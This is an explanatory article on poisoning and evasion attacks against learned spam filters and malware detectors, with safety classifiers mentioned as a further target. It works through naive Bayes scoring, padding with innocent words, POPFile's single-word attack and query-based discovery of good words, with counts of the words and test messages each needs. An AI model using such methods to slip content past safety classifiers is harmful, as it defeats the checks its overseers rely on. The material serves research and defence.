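# Data poisoning of spam filters and safety classifiers through benign-looking features

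## How a learned filter scores a message, and where an attacker can influence it

Spam filters identify junk email, malware detectors identify malicious programs, and safety classifiers identify requests to a language model, or answers from it, that break a safety policy. All three are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, here harmful and harmless. Engineers usually train them on examples that people or other software have already labelled, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. A learning algorithm infers from the labels which properties indicate that an input is harmful and which indicate that it is harmless.

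Attackers can easily copy many properties of harmless inputs. A spammer can paste office vocabulary into an advertisement, and a malware author can make a program import the same library functions as ordinary software. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, placing chosen material among the training examples so that the finished classifier weighs the evidence wrongly. The mechanism is easiest to see in spam filters, because a simple one does little more than add up numbers.

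### From labelled mail to a score

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek built two such filters using mail from 2004. They trained the filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had received and marked as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first days of May 2004.

The algorithm works on a list of features, which are properties of the input such as the presence of the word "mortgage". Lowd and Meek took every word or similar unit in the subject and body, added details from the message headers, and dropped whatever occurred fewer than ten times, which left just under 290,000 features. This process discards word order, so a filter that uses single words cannot distinguish messages that contain the same words in a different order. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010)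 gives the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", whose words also make up the harmless advice "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?"

Training gives each feature a weight, which is the amount it adds to a message's score. A positive weight is evidence that the message is harmful, and a negative weight is evidence that it is harmless. The filter adds up the weights of the features it finds in a new message and flags the message if the total is above a threshold.

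Naive Bayes, which Lowd and Meek describe as the most popular spam filter of the time, gets its weights by counting. Its score is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The first term represents the evidence before the filter examines the message. P(spam) is the share of all incoming mail that is spam and P(legit) is the rest, so if half of the mail is spam, the term is log 1, which is zero. Each X<sub>i</sub> is a feature, and P(X<sub>i</sub> | spam) is the share of spam messages that have it. Dividing this by the same share for legitimate mail gives how many times more common the feature is in spam. Taking the logarithm turns a product of these ratios into a sum, and a feature that is equally common in both classes contributes zero. The logarithm of each ratio is the feature's log-likelihood ratio, which naive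 Bayes uses as the feature's weight.

Some invented numbers may help. Suppose "mortgage" occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. Its weight is the natural logarithm of 8, or +2.08. Suppose "attached" occurs in 2% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, which gives a weight of −1.61. A message with both words scores +0.47, meaning that the odds are about 1.6 to 1 in favour of spam. (Absent words count too, since absence is also a value that X<sub>i</sub> can take, but the amount for a rare word is tiny. A message without "mortgage" loses about 0.07.)

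With raw counts alone, a word that occurs a few times in spam and never in legitimate mail would get an infinite weight. To prevent this, the designer smooths the estimates, in effect by adding a small imaginary count for every word in each class. In Lowd and Meek's filter, the size of this adjustment determined the weights of such words.

Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, features occur independently of one another. This assumption lets the filter simply add the terms. Real language constantly violates it, which is useful to attackers.

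Logistic regression, which the spam papers call "maximum entropy" or "maxent", ends in the same kind of sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)}=\lambda_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i X_i$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. On the right, X<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if it lacks it, λ<sub>i</sub> is the feature's weight, and λ<sub>0</sub> is a constant added for every message. Naive Bayes and logistic regression differ in how they set the weights. Naive Bayes computes each weight from that feature's counts alone. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights jointly to predict the training labels as well as possible, so the weight of "mortgage" depends on which other words tend to appear with it.

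Fitting the weights jointly makes a filter more accurate. With both filters set to flag 10% of legitimate mail by mistake, Lowd and Meek's logistic regression let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. It also had more extreme weights. To compare the two, they rescaled the scores so that the median caught spam message had a margin (the distance between its score and the threshold) of exactly 1. The most negative weight was then −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in logistic regression, so a single well-chosen word could remove nearly two thirds of a typical caught spam message's margin in logistic regression.

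Many filters are more complicated than either formula. SpamBayes, a free filter that researchers have often attacked, computes a spam score for each word and combines the most significant scores with a statistical test, though it too treats words as independent. According to Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Gmail combined a large linear classifier (one that adds up weights, as above) with a neural network, a reputation system and other techniques. Malware detectors often use decision trees, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others. A fixed weight per feature only approximates how these systems work, but they also learn from examples and classify inputs that strangers send.

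### Two errors, one threshold

A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. The threshold determines how many of each a filter produces. With a threshold of 0, the invented message above (+0.47) goes to the spam folder, while with a threshold of 1 it reaches the inbox. If the message is an advertisement, the threshold of 1 produces a false negative. If it is a letter from the reader's bank, the threshold of 0 produces a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate mail, and no threshold eliminates both errors as long as the scores of spam and legitimate mail overlap.

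In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues pointed out that typical users read most of their inbox but hardly ever open the spam folder. A false positive therefore usually means a lost message, which is worse than having to delete one more advertisement after a false negative. SpamBayes adds a middle label, "unsure", but too many unsure messages are nearly as troublesome, since somebody has to read them.

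Filter builders therefore tend to fix the false positive rate first and then measure how many harmful messages get through. Lowd and Meek's 10% false positive rate looks very high for a mail service. They attribute part of it to the labels, because users mislabel messages by accident or on purpose, or disagree about what spam is. They also tried 5% and found the resulting filters easier to fool. This is expected, because fewer false positives require a higher threshold, which leaves caught spam with a smaller margin. A rate fixed in advance may not hold on new data. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, trained a malware detector with a target of 0.5% false positives. On files held back for the final test, it flagged 3.2% of the harmless ones and missed 5.3% of the malware.

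### Changing the input or changing the training data

All of these rates depend on an assumption that Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, which is that the inputs a filter will judge come from the same distribution as its training examples. An attacker can break this assumption by changing either the training examples or the inputs.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it, without changing the classifier's weights. In the invented example, a spammer who adds one more word with the weight of "attached" lowers the total from +0.47 to −1.14, which is below the threshold of zero, so the filter lets the message through. Bursztein describes a real case in which a spammer noticed that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer put an invisible attachment first and filled it with the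 names of reputable web domains. Recipients saw the advertisement, but the classifier also processed the domain names. These are benign-looking features, which are common in harmless inputs and can be added to a harmful one without defeating its purpose. The second condition is stricter for malware because the program must still run, but Biggio and Roli note in *Wild Patterns* that an attacker can meet it by inserting code that never executes, provided that the detector inspects files without running them.

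Poisoning means influencing the training data so that the classifier learns wrongly. Suppose a training set has 1,000 spam messages, 20 of which contain "attached", and an attacker sends 100 more that all contain the word. The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam. "Attached" now occurs in 120 of 1,100 spam messages, or 10.9%, against an unchanged 10% of legitimate mail, and its weight moves from −1.61 to +0.09. The word used to be evidence that a message was legitimate, but it is now weak evidence of spam in every email the filter scores.

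An attacker can also combine data poisoning with changes to the inputs. Poisoned examples train the classifier to associate a chosen feature, called a marker, with harmlessness, and the attacker later adds the marker to harmful inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this a backdoor attack and describes it as the only kind of attack in the literature that requires control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

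### How outsiders reach the training data

Poisoning is a practical threat because spam and malware keep changing, so companies can't train a filter just once on data they collected themselves. Nelson and colleagues assume an organisation that retrains SpamBayes on its users' mail every week or so, and they list the ways an attacker's messages could enter the training data. If the organisation trains on all the mail it receives, anything the attacker sends becomes training data. If employees label a training set by hand, the attacker's messages enter it as spam, since they are spam. Even an organisation that retrains only on the filter's mistakes may take in a message that the attacker designed to be misjudged. The attacker doesn't need to break into a computer for any of this. In this scenario, the attacker's messages are always labelled "spam", and the attacker can write any body text but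 not any header.

Some filters are trained with automatic verdicts as labels, so a wrong verdict becomes a wrong label. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) tested a filter in "train-on-everything" mode, in which the filter classifies each message and then retrains on it as if the verdict were correct. Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes a commercial spam model that learns from message headers, using the verdicts of the company's anti-spam engine as labels.

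User reports let people outside the company supply labels as well as messages. Gmail relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback", according to Google's *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, reports that the more advanced spammer groups regularly flagged huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter in their favour, with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not report how far any of these attempts moved the filter.

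Malware detectors depend even more on data from strangers. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, explain that good detection takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and that harmless software is especially hard to cover because there is so much of it. Security companies therefore buy files from shared platforms to which anyone, including an attacker, can submit. The platforms label each file with a pool of antivirus engines. An attacker can't choose those labels, but can submit a harmless program containing a marker, which the engines then correctly label as harmless. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day, too many to check by hand.

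Something similar happened in the antivirus industry. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, a site that runs submitted files through many antivirus engines, and that several companies, including Kaspersky, then flagged clean files as malicious. Reuters reported that the files Kaspersky misjudged came from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games platform Steam. In the same article, former employees accused Kaspersky of doing this to its rivals, which the company denied. The head of its competitor Dr.Web told Krebs on Security (2015) that both firms had experimented with ways to expose vendors who accepted shared malware data blindly. Who was responsible remains disputed, and the false detections may not have come from learned classifiers, but classifiers now learn from data shared through the same channel.

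### Sorting the attacks

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by three independent properties. One is influence, or whether the attack alters the training data. A "causative" attack does and an "exploratory" attack doesn't. Biggio and Roli note that these are now better known as poisoning and evasion. Another property is the type of error the attacker wants. "Integrity" attacks are meant to cause false negatives, which let harmful input through, while "availability" attacks are usually meant to cause false positives, which block legitimate traffic. The table gives a spam example from Barreno and colleagues for each combination of these two properties.

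| | Harmful mail gets in | Legitimate mail is lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning** | Before a campaign, send innocent messages built from the words of the coming spam, so that the filter learns to pass it | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| **Evasion** | Disguise the typical spam words in a message, or add words that are typical of legitimate mail | Send spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the inbox |

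The remaining property is specificity, which is whether an attack concerns a particular message (targeted) or a broad class of messages (indiscriminate). For example, a contractor who wants a customer's filter to block a rival's bid can send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. A spammer who wants the filter to block so much ordinary mail that its owner switches it off doesn't need those details. Barreno and colleagues treat specificity as a spectrum, with many attacks somewhere in between.

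The classification is based on the error an attack causes, which can differ from the attacker's motive. The spammer in the last example causes false positives, but he wants an inbox without a filter so that his advertisements arrive. The example in the bottom right cell of the table, burying an inbox in replies, hardly involves the filter. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks in this category on learning systems, presumably because someone who can't influence the training data has easier ways to block a service.

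Older writing on spam does not clearly separate evasion from poisoning. Graham-Cumming's survey uses "Bayesian poisoning" for both adding innocent words to get a spam message delivered (type I) and turning innocent words into signs of spam (type II). This numbering reverses the convention in statistics, where a false positive is a type I error. Boing Boing (2004) had already described the second attack, in which a spammer puts a chosen word in his messages so that users who report them teach their filters to block later mail containing it. The two attacks are easy to confuse because one message can carry out both. Innocent words help the message get past the filter, and when the recipient reports it, the same words enter the training data as evidence of spam.

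"Dictionary attack" has also been used in two senses. Lowd and Meek use it for adding random dictionary words to a spam message to evade a filter, and Nelson and colleagues use it for poisoning a filter with spam that contains a whole dictionary. From here on, "dictionary attack" has the poisoning sense, "evasion" refers only to changes in the input, and "poisoning" refers only to changes in the training data, even where the original papers use different terms.

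## Why counting related words as separate evidence helps the attacker

Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently within each class, so it counts related words as separate evidence. A spammer can exploit this by using benign-looking words that usually appear together, which makes a message seem far more legitimate than the evidence justifies.

### Nine words that are really one

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so a filter starts each message at a score of 0, and it flags any message that ends above 0. An advertisement containing three spam words, each with a weight of +2, scores +6, or odds of about 403 to 1 that it is spam.

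The spammer now pastes nine harmless words under the advertisement. Each occurs in 1% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, so each has a weight of ln(0.01/0.02), or −0.69. One such word is weak evidence because it only halves the odds that the message is spam. But the nine words together subtract 6.24 from the score, which drops to −0.24, and the filter lets the advertisement through.

This would be correct if the nine words were independent. The share of spam containing all nine would be 0.01<sup>9</sup>, or 10<sup>−18</sup>. The share of legitimate mail containing all nine would be 0.02<sup>9</sup>, which is 512 times as large. Finding all nine words in one message would then be strong evidence that it was legitimate.

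Now suppose that the nine words make up a standard signature, which a mail program adds under every message, and that they never occur apart. All nine then appear together in 1% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 2. Naive Bayes gets 512 because it counts the same evidence nine times. The signature is one piece of evidence with a weight of −0.69, so the right score is +5.31, or odds of about 202 to 1 in favour of spam.

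(The figure of +5.31 takes the three spam words to be independent. If they too always came as one phrase, the right score would be 2 − 0.69, or +1.31, and the filter should still flag the message.)

Double counting can also exaggerate the evidence of spam. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* reports that fragments of HTML, the formatting code of web pages, tended to appear together, such as "font", "table" and the code for the colour red. The filter had learned them from spam, so it wrongly penalised legitimate mail that used HTML. The developers got their best results by removing most of these clues. Such errors don't cancel out the spammer's gain, because he chooses the words in his message. He can leave out phrases that the filter overcounts as evidence of spam and add phrases that it overcounts as evidence of legitimate mail.

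### Why naive Bayes works well on ordinary data

Naive Bayes can classify well even when its independence assumption fails badly. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, tested it on 28 data sets, most of them unrelated to text, against three more sophisticated learning methods. It was more accurate than a standard decision tree program on 19 of the 28 and less accurate on 9. Many of the data sets had features that depended heavily on each other, but the degree of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes compared with the other methods.

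Their explanation is that a classifier only has to put the score on the correct side of the threshold. If the true probability of a class is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates 0.99, the decision is correct even though the estimate is far off. Double counting related words usually inflates a score that already had the correct sign.

They show this with a small example that resembles the signature. A classifier sees three features, of which one is an exact copy of another, and the remaining one is independent. Let *p* be the probability of the harmful class given the copied feature alone, and *q* the probability given the independent feature alone, with both classes equally common. The correct rule counts the copied feature once and chooses "harmful" when

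$$q>1-p$$

Naive Bayes counts it twice and chooses "harmful" when

$$q>\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

The two rules disagree only when the copied feature and the independent one indicate opposite classes and the independent one is somewhat stronger. This happens for about 10% of all possible combinations of *p* and *q*. Counting the feature nine times instead of twice, which changes the exponent from 2 to 9, raises the share to only about 21%.

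The padded advertisement falls in the remaining fifth. The probability of spam is 1/3 given the signature alone and 0.9975 given the three spam words alone. The correct rule flags the message because the probability from the spam words is well above the required 0.667. Counting the signature nine times raises the requirement to 0.998, which the message narrowly misses, so it is not flagged.

In ordinary mail, an office signature rarely appears under an advertisement. A message with the signature usually has other signs of being legitimate, so counting the signature nine times pushes the score further in the right direction. The spammer combines the two because they don't normally go together. Domingos and Pazzani trained on a random two thirds of each data set and tested on the rest, so their accuracies are averages over examples that nobody had chosen to fool the classifier. An attacker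 needs only one kind of message that the classifier gets wrong, and a classifier with excellent average accuracy can still fail on every message of a particular kind.

Another, smaller mismatch is that their result treats both types of error as equally bad, whereas a spam filter's owner sets the threshold to protect legitimate mail. They left errors of unequal severity for later work.

Good results on ordinary data also give developers little reason to repair the independence assumption. Domingos and Pazzani tried merging the two most dependent features of an artificial problem into one, and accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.1%. Merging the two least dependent features raised it to 96.9%. Spam researchers had a similar experience with filters that score phrases as well as the single words in them. One remedy for this overlap was to let each word of the message count in only one feature. In *How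 low can you go?*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Yerazunis (2003) reported that his version of this remedy increased the errors on his standard test mail from 68 to 80. Replacing the Bayesian model with a Markov model reduced them to 56. This was one person's test on one collection, and neither his experiment nor the earlier one included attacks, so they could not show how much the repair helps against deliberate padding.

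### Fisher's method in SpamBayes

SpamBayes combines its word scores using a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent tests. Each word's score, *f*, lies between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam).

Fisher's method combines the p-values of several independent tests. A test's p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is nothing to find. In that case, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and −2 times the sum of the natural logarithms of *n* independent p-values follows a chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. A value that is too large for this distribution means that the p-values are, taken together, suspiciously small.

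SpamBayes puts word scores where the p-values should be. As Nelson, Barreno and colleagues set out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, it computes

$$H=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\ln f(w)\Big),\qquad I=\frac{1+H-S}{2}$$

Here χ²<sub>2n</sub>(…) is the share of the distribution below the value in brackets. *H* is close to 0 when the message has many words with very low scores, so a small *H* is evidence that the message is legitimate. *S* is the same calculation with 1 − *f* in place of *f*, and a small *S* is evidence of spam. The final score *I* runs from 0 to 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if *I* is at most 0.15, spam if *I* is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

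Using 2*n assumes that words are independent, because it counts each one as a separate test. Robinson, who proposed the method in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, knew that words are not independent but argued that this doesn't matter. Fisher's method tests the hypothesis that a message is a random collection of unrelated words. Nobody believes this hypothesis, and the filter's job is to reject it in favor of either spam or legitimate mail. Related words tend to push a message's scores in the same direction, which makes the hypothesis easier to reject, so he concluded that departures from independence "usually work in our favor". In tests on large numbers of human-labelled messages, the method agreed with people more consistently than naive Bayes, although Robinson was not certain that its handling of dependence was the reason.

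His "usually" has the same limits as Domingos and Pazzani's result. The table applies both filters to the nine-word example. On SpamBayes's scale, a weight of +2 corresponds to a score of 0.88 and a weight of −0.69 to 0.33, ignoring SpamBayes's small correction for rare words.

| Message | Naive Bayes | SpamBayes |
|---|---|---|
| Three spam words | +6.00, flagged | 0.97, spam |
| With the signature counted as one word | +5.31, flagged | 0.92, spam |
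| With the signature counted as nine words | −0.24, let through | 0.49, unsure |

Double counting changes the verdict in both filters, but it works differently in SpamBayes. Most of the drop in score comes from *S*, which rises from 0.05 to 0.69. The three spam words keep their high scores, but three high scores are less unusual among twelve tests than among three. The padding therefore dilutes the evidence of spam as well as adding evidence that the message is legitimate.

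SpamBayes also reacts differently when the evidence is strong on both sides. Robinson's example is a person who forwards a spam message to a friend to discuss it. *H* and *S* are then both near 0, and the final score is near 0.5. If an advertisement has 20 spam words that score 0.95 each, and the spammer pads it with innocent words that score 0.02 each, a naive Bayes sum lets it through after 16 innocent words. SpamBayes changes its verdict to "unsure" after only 6, but the spammer needs 46 to make it "legitimate". Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, but others leave them in the inbox, so 6 words are enough to get the advertisement there.

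### What a limit on the number of words changes

SpamBayes uses at most 150 words of a message, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores every word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Padding a message with near-neutral words therefore has no effect. Mildly innocent words have some effect, but only until the 150-word limit is reached, and they can't displace a spam word with a more extreme score.

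Strongly innocent words can displace spam words, because the filter uses only a limited number of words and picks those with scores furthest from 0.5. A score of 0.02 is further from 0.5 than a score of 0.95, so once the limit is reached, each additional innocent word pushes out a spam word. With 150 innocent words in the example above, the filter would use none of the 20 spam words. The spammer needs only 46 innocent words, which fit within the limit alongside the 20 spam words.

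Lowering the limit on how many words a filter counts reduces the number of innocent words an attacker needs to crowd out the suspicious ones. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* uses only the 15 most significant words, because a filter that uses all of them tends to miss longer spam. With that limit and a naive Bayes sum, an attacker needs only 7 innocent words to get the same advertisement through, compared with 16 when the filter counts every word.

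The developers chose 150 without attackers in mind. Tim Peters, one of the developers, explained in a mailing list message, *training problem?* (2003), that much higher values could cause numerical errors in the chi-square calculation, and that the exact limit made little difference as long as it was at least 30 or so. He added that most emails don't have 150 words. Peters's earlier message, *optimal max_discriminators for chi2* (2002), quotes a colleague who tried limits between 15 and 300 and found "no trend at all" in the penalty assigned to errors. Because the limit hardly matters on ordinary mail, tuning it on such mail can't show how it affects padding.

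### One word, a thousand times

POPFile, another spam filter that users trained on their own mail, took double counting to an extreme. It used every word in a message except those on a list of very common words, and counted every repetition. If "Viagra" appeared ten times, POPFile applied the word's weight ten times, on the theory that a repeated word is more important.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, tested this on a pharmacy advertisement that one of them had received. POPFile gave it a spam probability of 0.999829, or about +8.7 on the scale used here. They then picked a word at random from the 1,000 most common English words and got "one". This user's filter rated "one" as almost neutral, at 0.464 for spam against 0.536 for legitimate mail, so its weight was only −0.143. Pasting it in 1,000 times lowered the score by 143, and POPFile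 classified the advertisement as legitimate with near certainty. By the same arithmetic, 61 copies would have been enough to bring the score below zero.

The attacker needs no access to the filter, only a word that leans slightly towards legitimate mail. Guillion and Graham-Cumming found that in the filters of several long-time users, between 50% and 80% of the most common English words leaned that way. They concluded that repeating one randomly chosen common word would get a spam message past the filter 50% to 80% of the time, whereas POPFile's users normally reported missing less than 1% of spam. This is an estimate from word lists, and the article demonstrates the trick on only one advertisement. But there is little doubt that the trick works, since enough repetitions of any word that leans towards legitimate mail will outweigh the rest of the message.

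A user who corrected the mistake made things worse. POPFile then learned from the message that "one" had occurred another 1,000 times in spam. To show the effect, Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages, padded with 1,000 copies each of "thanks", "next" and "end", and relabelled them as spam after POPFile had let them through. A friendly reply containing all three words, which POPFile had previously passed, now counted as spam. They had chosen the words to fit that reply. (The spam probability they print for it is identical, to the last digit, to that of the pharmacy advertisement before the attack, so the figure may be a copying error.)

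The proposed defenses are to ignore more of the common words, ignore words with scores close to 0.5, or cap how many times a word can count in one message. SpamBayes already did the equivalent of the last two, because it skipped words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and considered only whether a word was present. A cap of one would have forced the spammer to find 61 different words like "one", which is more work but not very difficult in a language with thousands of common words.

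### Three causes and the defences against them

Double counting makes padding easier, but padding would still work without it. The filters in these examples share three properties that help the attacker, and a defence that changes one leaves the other two in place.

Logistic regression fits its weights jointly, so it can correct for words that always occur together. If the nine words of the signature never appear apart in the training mail, only the sum of their weights affects how well the filter fits, and that sum will end up near −0.69. The padded advertisement then scores about +5.31. But the spammer can replace the signature with nine words from nine unrelated kinds of mail. Each word is then separate evidence, so −0.24 is the right score by the standards of ordinary mail, and the advertisement gets through even though the filter has not counted any evidence twice. This is one reason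 joint fitting is not a sufficient defence. Lowd and Meek found that their logistic regression filter was vulnerable too.

The POPFile attack worked by repeating a feature with a tiny weight many times. Limiting the size of each weight prevents a single feature from deciding much, so the attacker has to add more features, but it doesn't limit how many he can add. Simply cutting every weight in the nine-word example to at most 0.5 would even help him, since the three spam words would then add 1.5 and the nine innocent ones subtract 4.5. A filter trained under such a limit should do better than this, because it would rely on more features from the start. Limiting the total that innocent words can subtract would restrict the attacker however many he added. If that limit were 3, the advertisement would keep a score of at least +3, though spam with a margin below 3 would still get through.

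**Weights that may be negative.** Padding lowers the score only because some features have negative weights, which count as evidence that a message is harmless. A sign constraint forbids negative weights, so adding a feature can never lower the score. The advertisement stays at +6 or higher however many words the spammer adds, whether or not they are related. Of the three changes, only this one ensures that the filter still catches every padded message it would have caught without the padding. The spammer can still remove or disguise the three spam words. The constraint also hurts legitimate mail, because if a bank's letter contains the same three words, its other words cannot lower its score.

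These defences change how a filter uses its weights, but they don't guarantee that its training data are trustworthy. When the POPFile user relabelled one padded message, it changed a word's count by 1,000. Limits on the training data, such as a cap on how much one example can contribute, address that problem, but they don't protect a filter trained on clean mail from padded messages.

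## Adding legitimate-looking words to spam

In a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message to get it past a trained filter. The advertisement with the nine-word signature was an invented example. To beat a real filter, the spammer has to find out which words the filter associates with legitimate mail, and add few enough of them that readers still notice the advertisement.

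In 2005 Lowd and Meek measured how hard this was for the two Hotmail filters described earlier, naive Bayes and logistic regression, by counting the added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. At the 10% false positive rate they used, the median blocked spam message has a margin of 1 on their scale, so words whose weights add up to −1 are enough.

### Guessing which words are innocent

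A spammer who can't test messages against the filter has to guess which words will help. Adding random dictionary words, the crudest approach, made messages look more like spam because the average dictionary word had a slightly positive weight in both filters. Many spammers were already using random words by then, and the filters had learned from their messages.

Common words did better, but each one subtracts very little from the spam score because these words are common in spam too. Lowd and Meek took the most frequent words from four collections of English: Reuters news articles from 1987, written British English, spoken British English, and messages from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Depending on the collection and the filter, a spammer would need between 845 and 2,110 of these words.

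Ranking words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in spam gave much shorter lists. The spammer doesn't need anyone's private mail for this, since spam is easy to collect. Lowd and Meek used a public archive of spam from April 2004. The list drawn from Reuters articles worked best against naive Bayes, where it took 112 words, but it took 735 against logistic regression. The Usenet list worked best against logistic regression, where it took 149 words, but it took 257 against naive Bayes, so a spammer who doesn't know which filter he faces can't count on the lower figures.

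Lowd and Meek calculated these numbers from the average weight of the words on each list, rather than by padding messages and counting how many got through. Some of the totals exceed the number of words on the list they came from, so it is better to treat them as a measure of how useful each kind of word is.

### Testing words on the filter

A spammer with an account behind the filter can send himself test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek designed two procedures for this, both starting with one legitimate message and one spam message. The spammer removes words from the legitimate message one at a time, then adds words from the spam, testing after every change until the filter flags the message. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are usually close to the filter's threshold.

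The spammer then takes the version that the filter barely flags and adds one dictionary word. If the filter now passes the message, the word has a negative weight and goes on the list. The first procedure stops once the list is long enough. It took fewer than 5,000 test messages on average, and in more than 60% of runs it found 100 words with fewer than 1,000 messages.

The second procedure also identifies the strongest good words by testing them against spam words. The spammer adds a spam word and a good word to a message that the filter barely flags. If the message passes, the good word outweighs the spam word. The spammer repeats this with different spam words to discard the weaker good words. This produces a better list but takes over 60,000 test messages.

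The table shows how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through. Where the spammer has to guess, the number is for the best of the four collections.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Looks more like spam | Looks more like spam |
| Common English words | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in English but rarer in spam | 112 | 149 |
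| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

Whether the testing is worth it depends on how many people share the filter. Lowd and Meek argue that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

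Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent this. *Adversarial Learning*, a companion work by Lowd and Meek, proved that when a filter adds up weights for words that are present or absent, an attacker who sees only its verdicts can always get a given message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests he needs grows only polynomially. He starts from a message that passes, then undoes changes or replaces pairs of changes with a single one until neither is possible, which guarantees that he is within that factor of two.

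If the filter gives wrong verdicts at random to confuse the attacker, he can repeat each test and go by the majority. The wrong verdicts also affect everyone else's mail. Graham-Cumming thought that cutting off feedback, such as bounce messages and remotely loaded images, would trivially defeat these attacks. That seems right for a filter trained on one person's mail, but it doesn't help a public mail service, where the spammer can open an account and check his own inbox.

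### The more accurate filter fell to fewer words

Logistic regression does not assume that words are independent, and it caught more ordinary spam than naive Bayes. Yet a spammer who could test words on it needed to add only 9 words to get spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes.

The filters' weights explain this. Nine words that add up to −1 have an average weight of −0.11, while 29 words with the same total have an average of about −0.034. Across all features with negative weights, the averages in the two filters were almost the same (−0.023 for logistic regression and −0.024 for naive Bayes), but logistic regression had some far more negative weights, the strongest nearly five times the strongest in naive Bayes. Systematic testing finds the words with these extreme weights. A guessed list mixes strong and weak words, so it benefits little from a few extreme weights, and the best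 guessed lists were slightly less effective against logistic regression.

The independence assumption therefore only partly explains why padding works. Fitting the weights jointly avoids double counting, but it can also give single words very large weights, which are just as useful to a spammer. When Lowd and Meek trained logistic regression to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed more words, though still fewer than against naive Bayes.

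### The dispute over real mailboxes

People who built and sold filters disagreed for years about whether padding worked. Graham-Cumming pointed out that their opinions tended to match their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said innocent words could get spam past Bayesian ones. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said such tricks had little if any success.

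Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam, although spammers had begun to add random words and chunks of books or news articles to their messages. The added text didn't look like spam, but it didn't look much like his mail either, so it had almost no effect on the score. Invented sender names such as Krystal and Louella even helped the filter, because none of his real correspondents had those names. He warned that spammers could use better padding and that filters might eventually have to recognise and ignore it.

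In a mailing list post titled *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, vogt (2004) described messages with two lines of advertising and twenty lines of random words that had passed through his Bayesian filter. The filter had given them a 70% probability of being spam, which was evidently too low to block them. Zdziarski (2004) replied in the same thread that random words still worked on poorly written filters but made spam easier for more modern ones to identify.

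Graham-Cumming tested padding on his own filter, POPFile, in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the padded copies got through. He then sent 10,000 copies to a single user, each containing an invisible remote image that let him detect when someone opened the message. He trained a second filter on which copies had arrived and found a small set of words that would get the message delivered. He considered this attack impractical, and blocking remote images stops it.

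Also in 2004, *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, by Wittel and Wu, showed that added words could get a spam message past SpamBayes. They took a short advertisement for spyware removal, consisting of a sender, a subject, one sentence and a link, and added between 10 and 400 words. For each number of added words, they made 1,000 versions with dictionary words and 1,000 with common English words, excluding common words typical of spam. With 50 common words, SpamBayes labelled 984 of the 1,000 versions "unsure" and none legitimate. With 100, it labelled 943 legitimate, and with 200, all of them. Dictionary words also worked, but it took 400 to get 858 versions labelled legitimate.

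Later accounts often say that 50 words were enough to beat SpamBayes, which is true only if an "unsure" rating counts as a success for the spammer. Whether it does depends on where the user's mail program puts "unsure" messages.

The same padding never got the advertisement past CRM114, a filter written by Yerazunis. This may be because CRM114 scores phrases as well as single words, and words drawn at random from a list rarely form phrases that occur in legitimate mail. Wittel and Wu did not test this explanation, and they noted that their experiment used a single advertisement and needed repeating on a larger scale.

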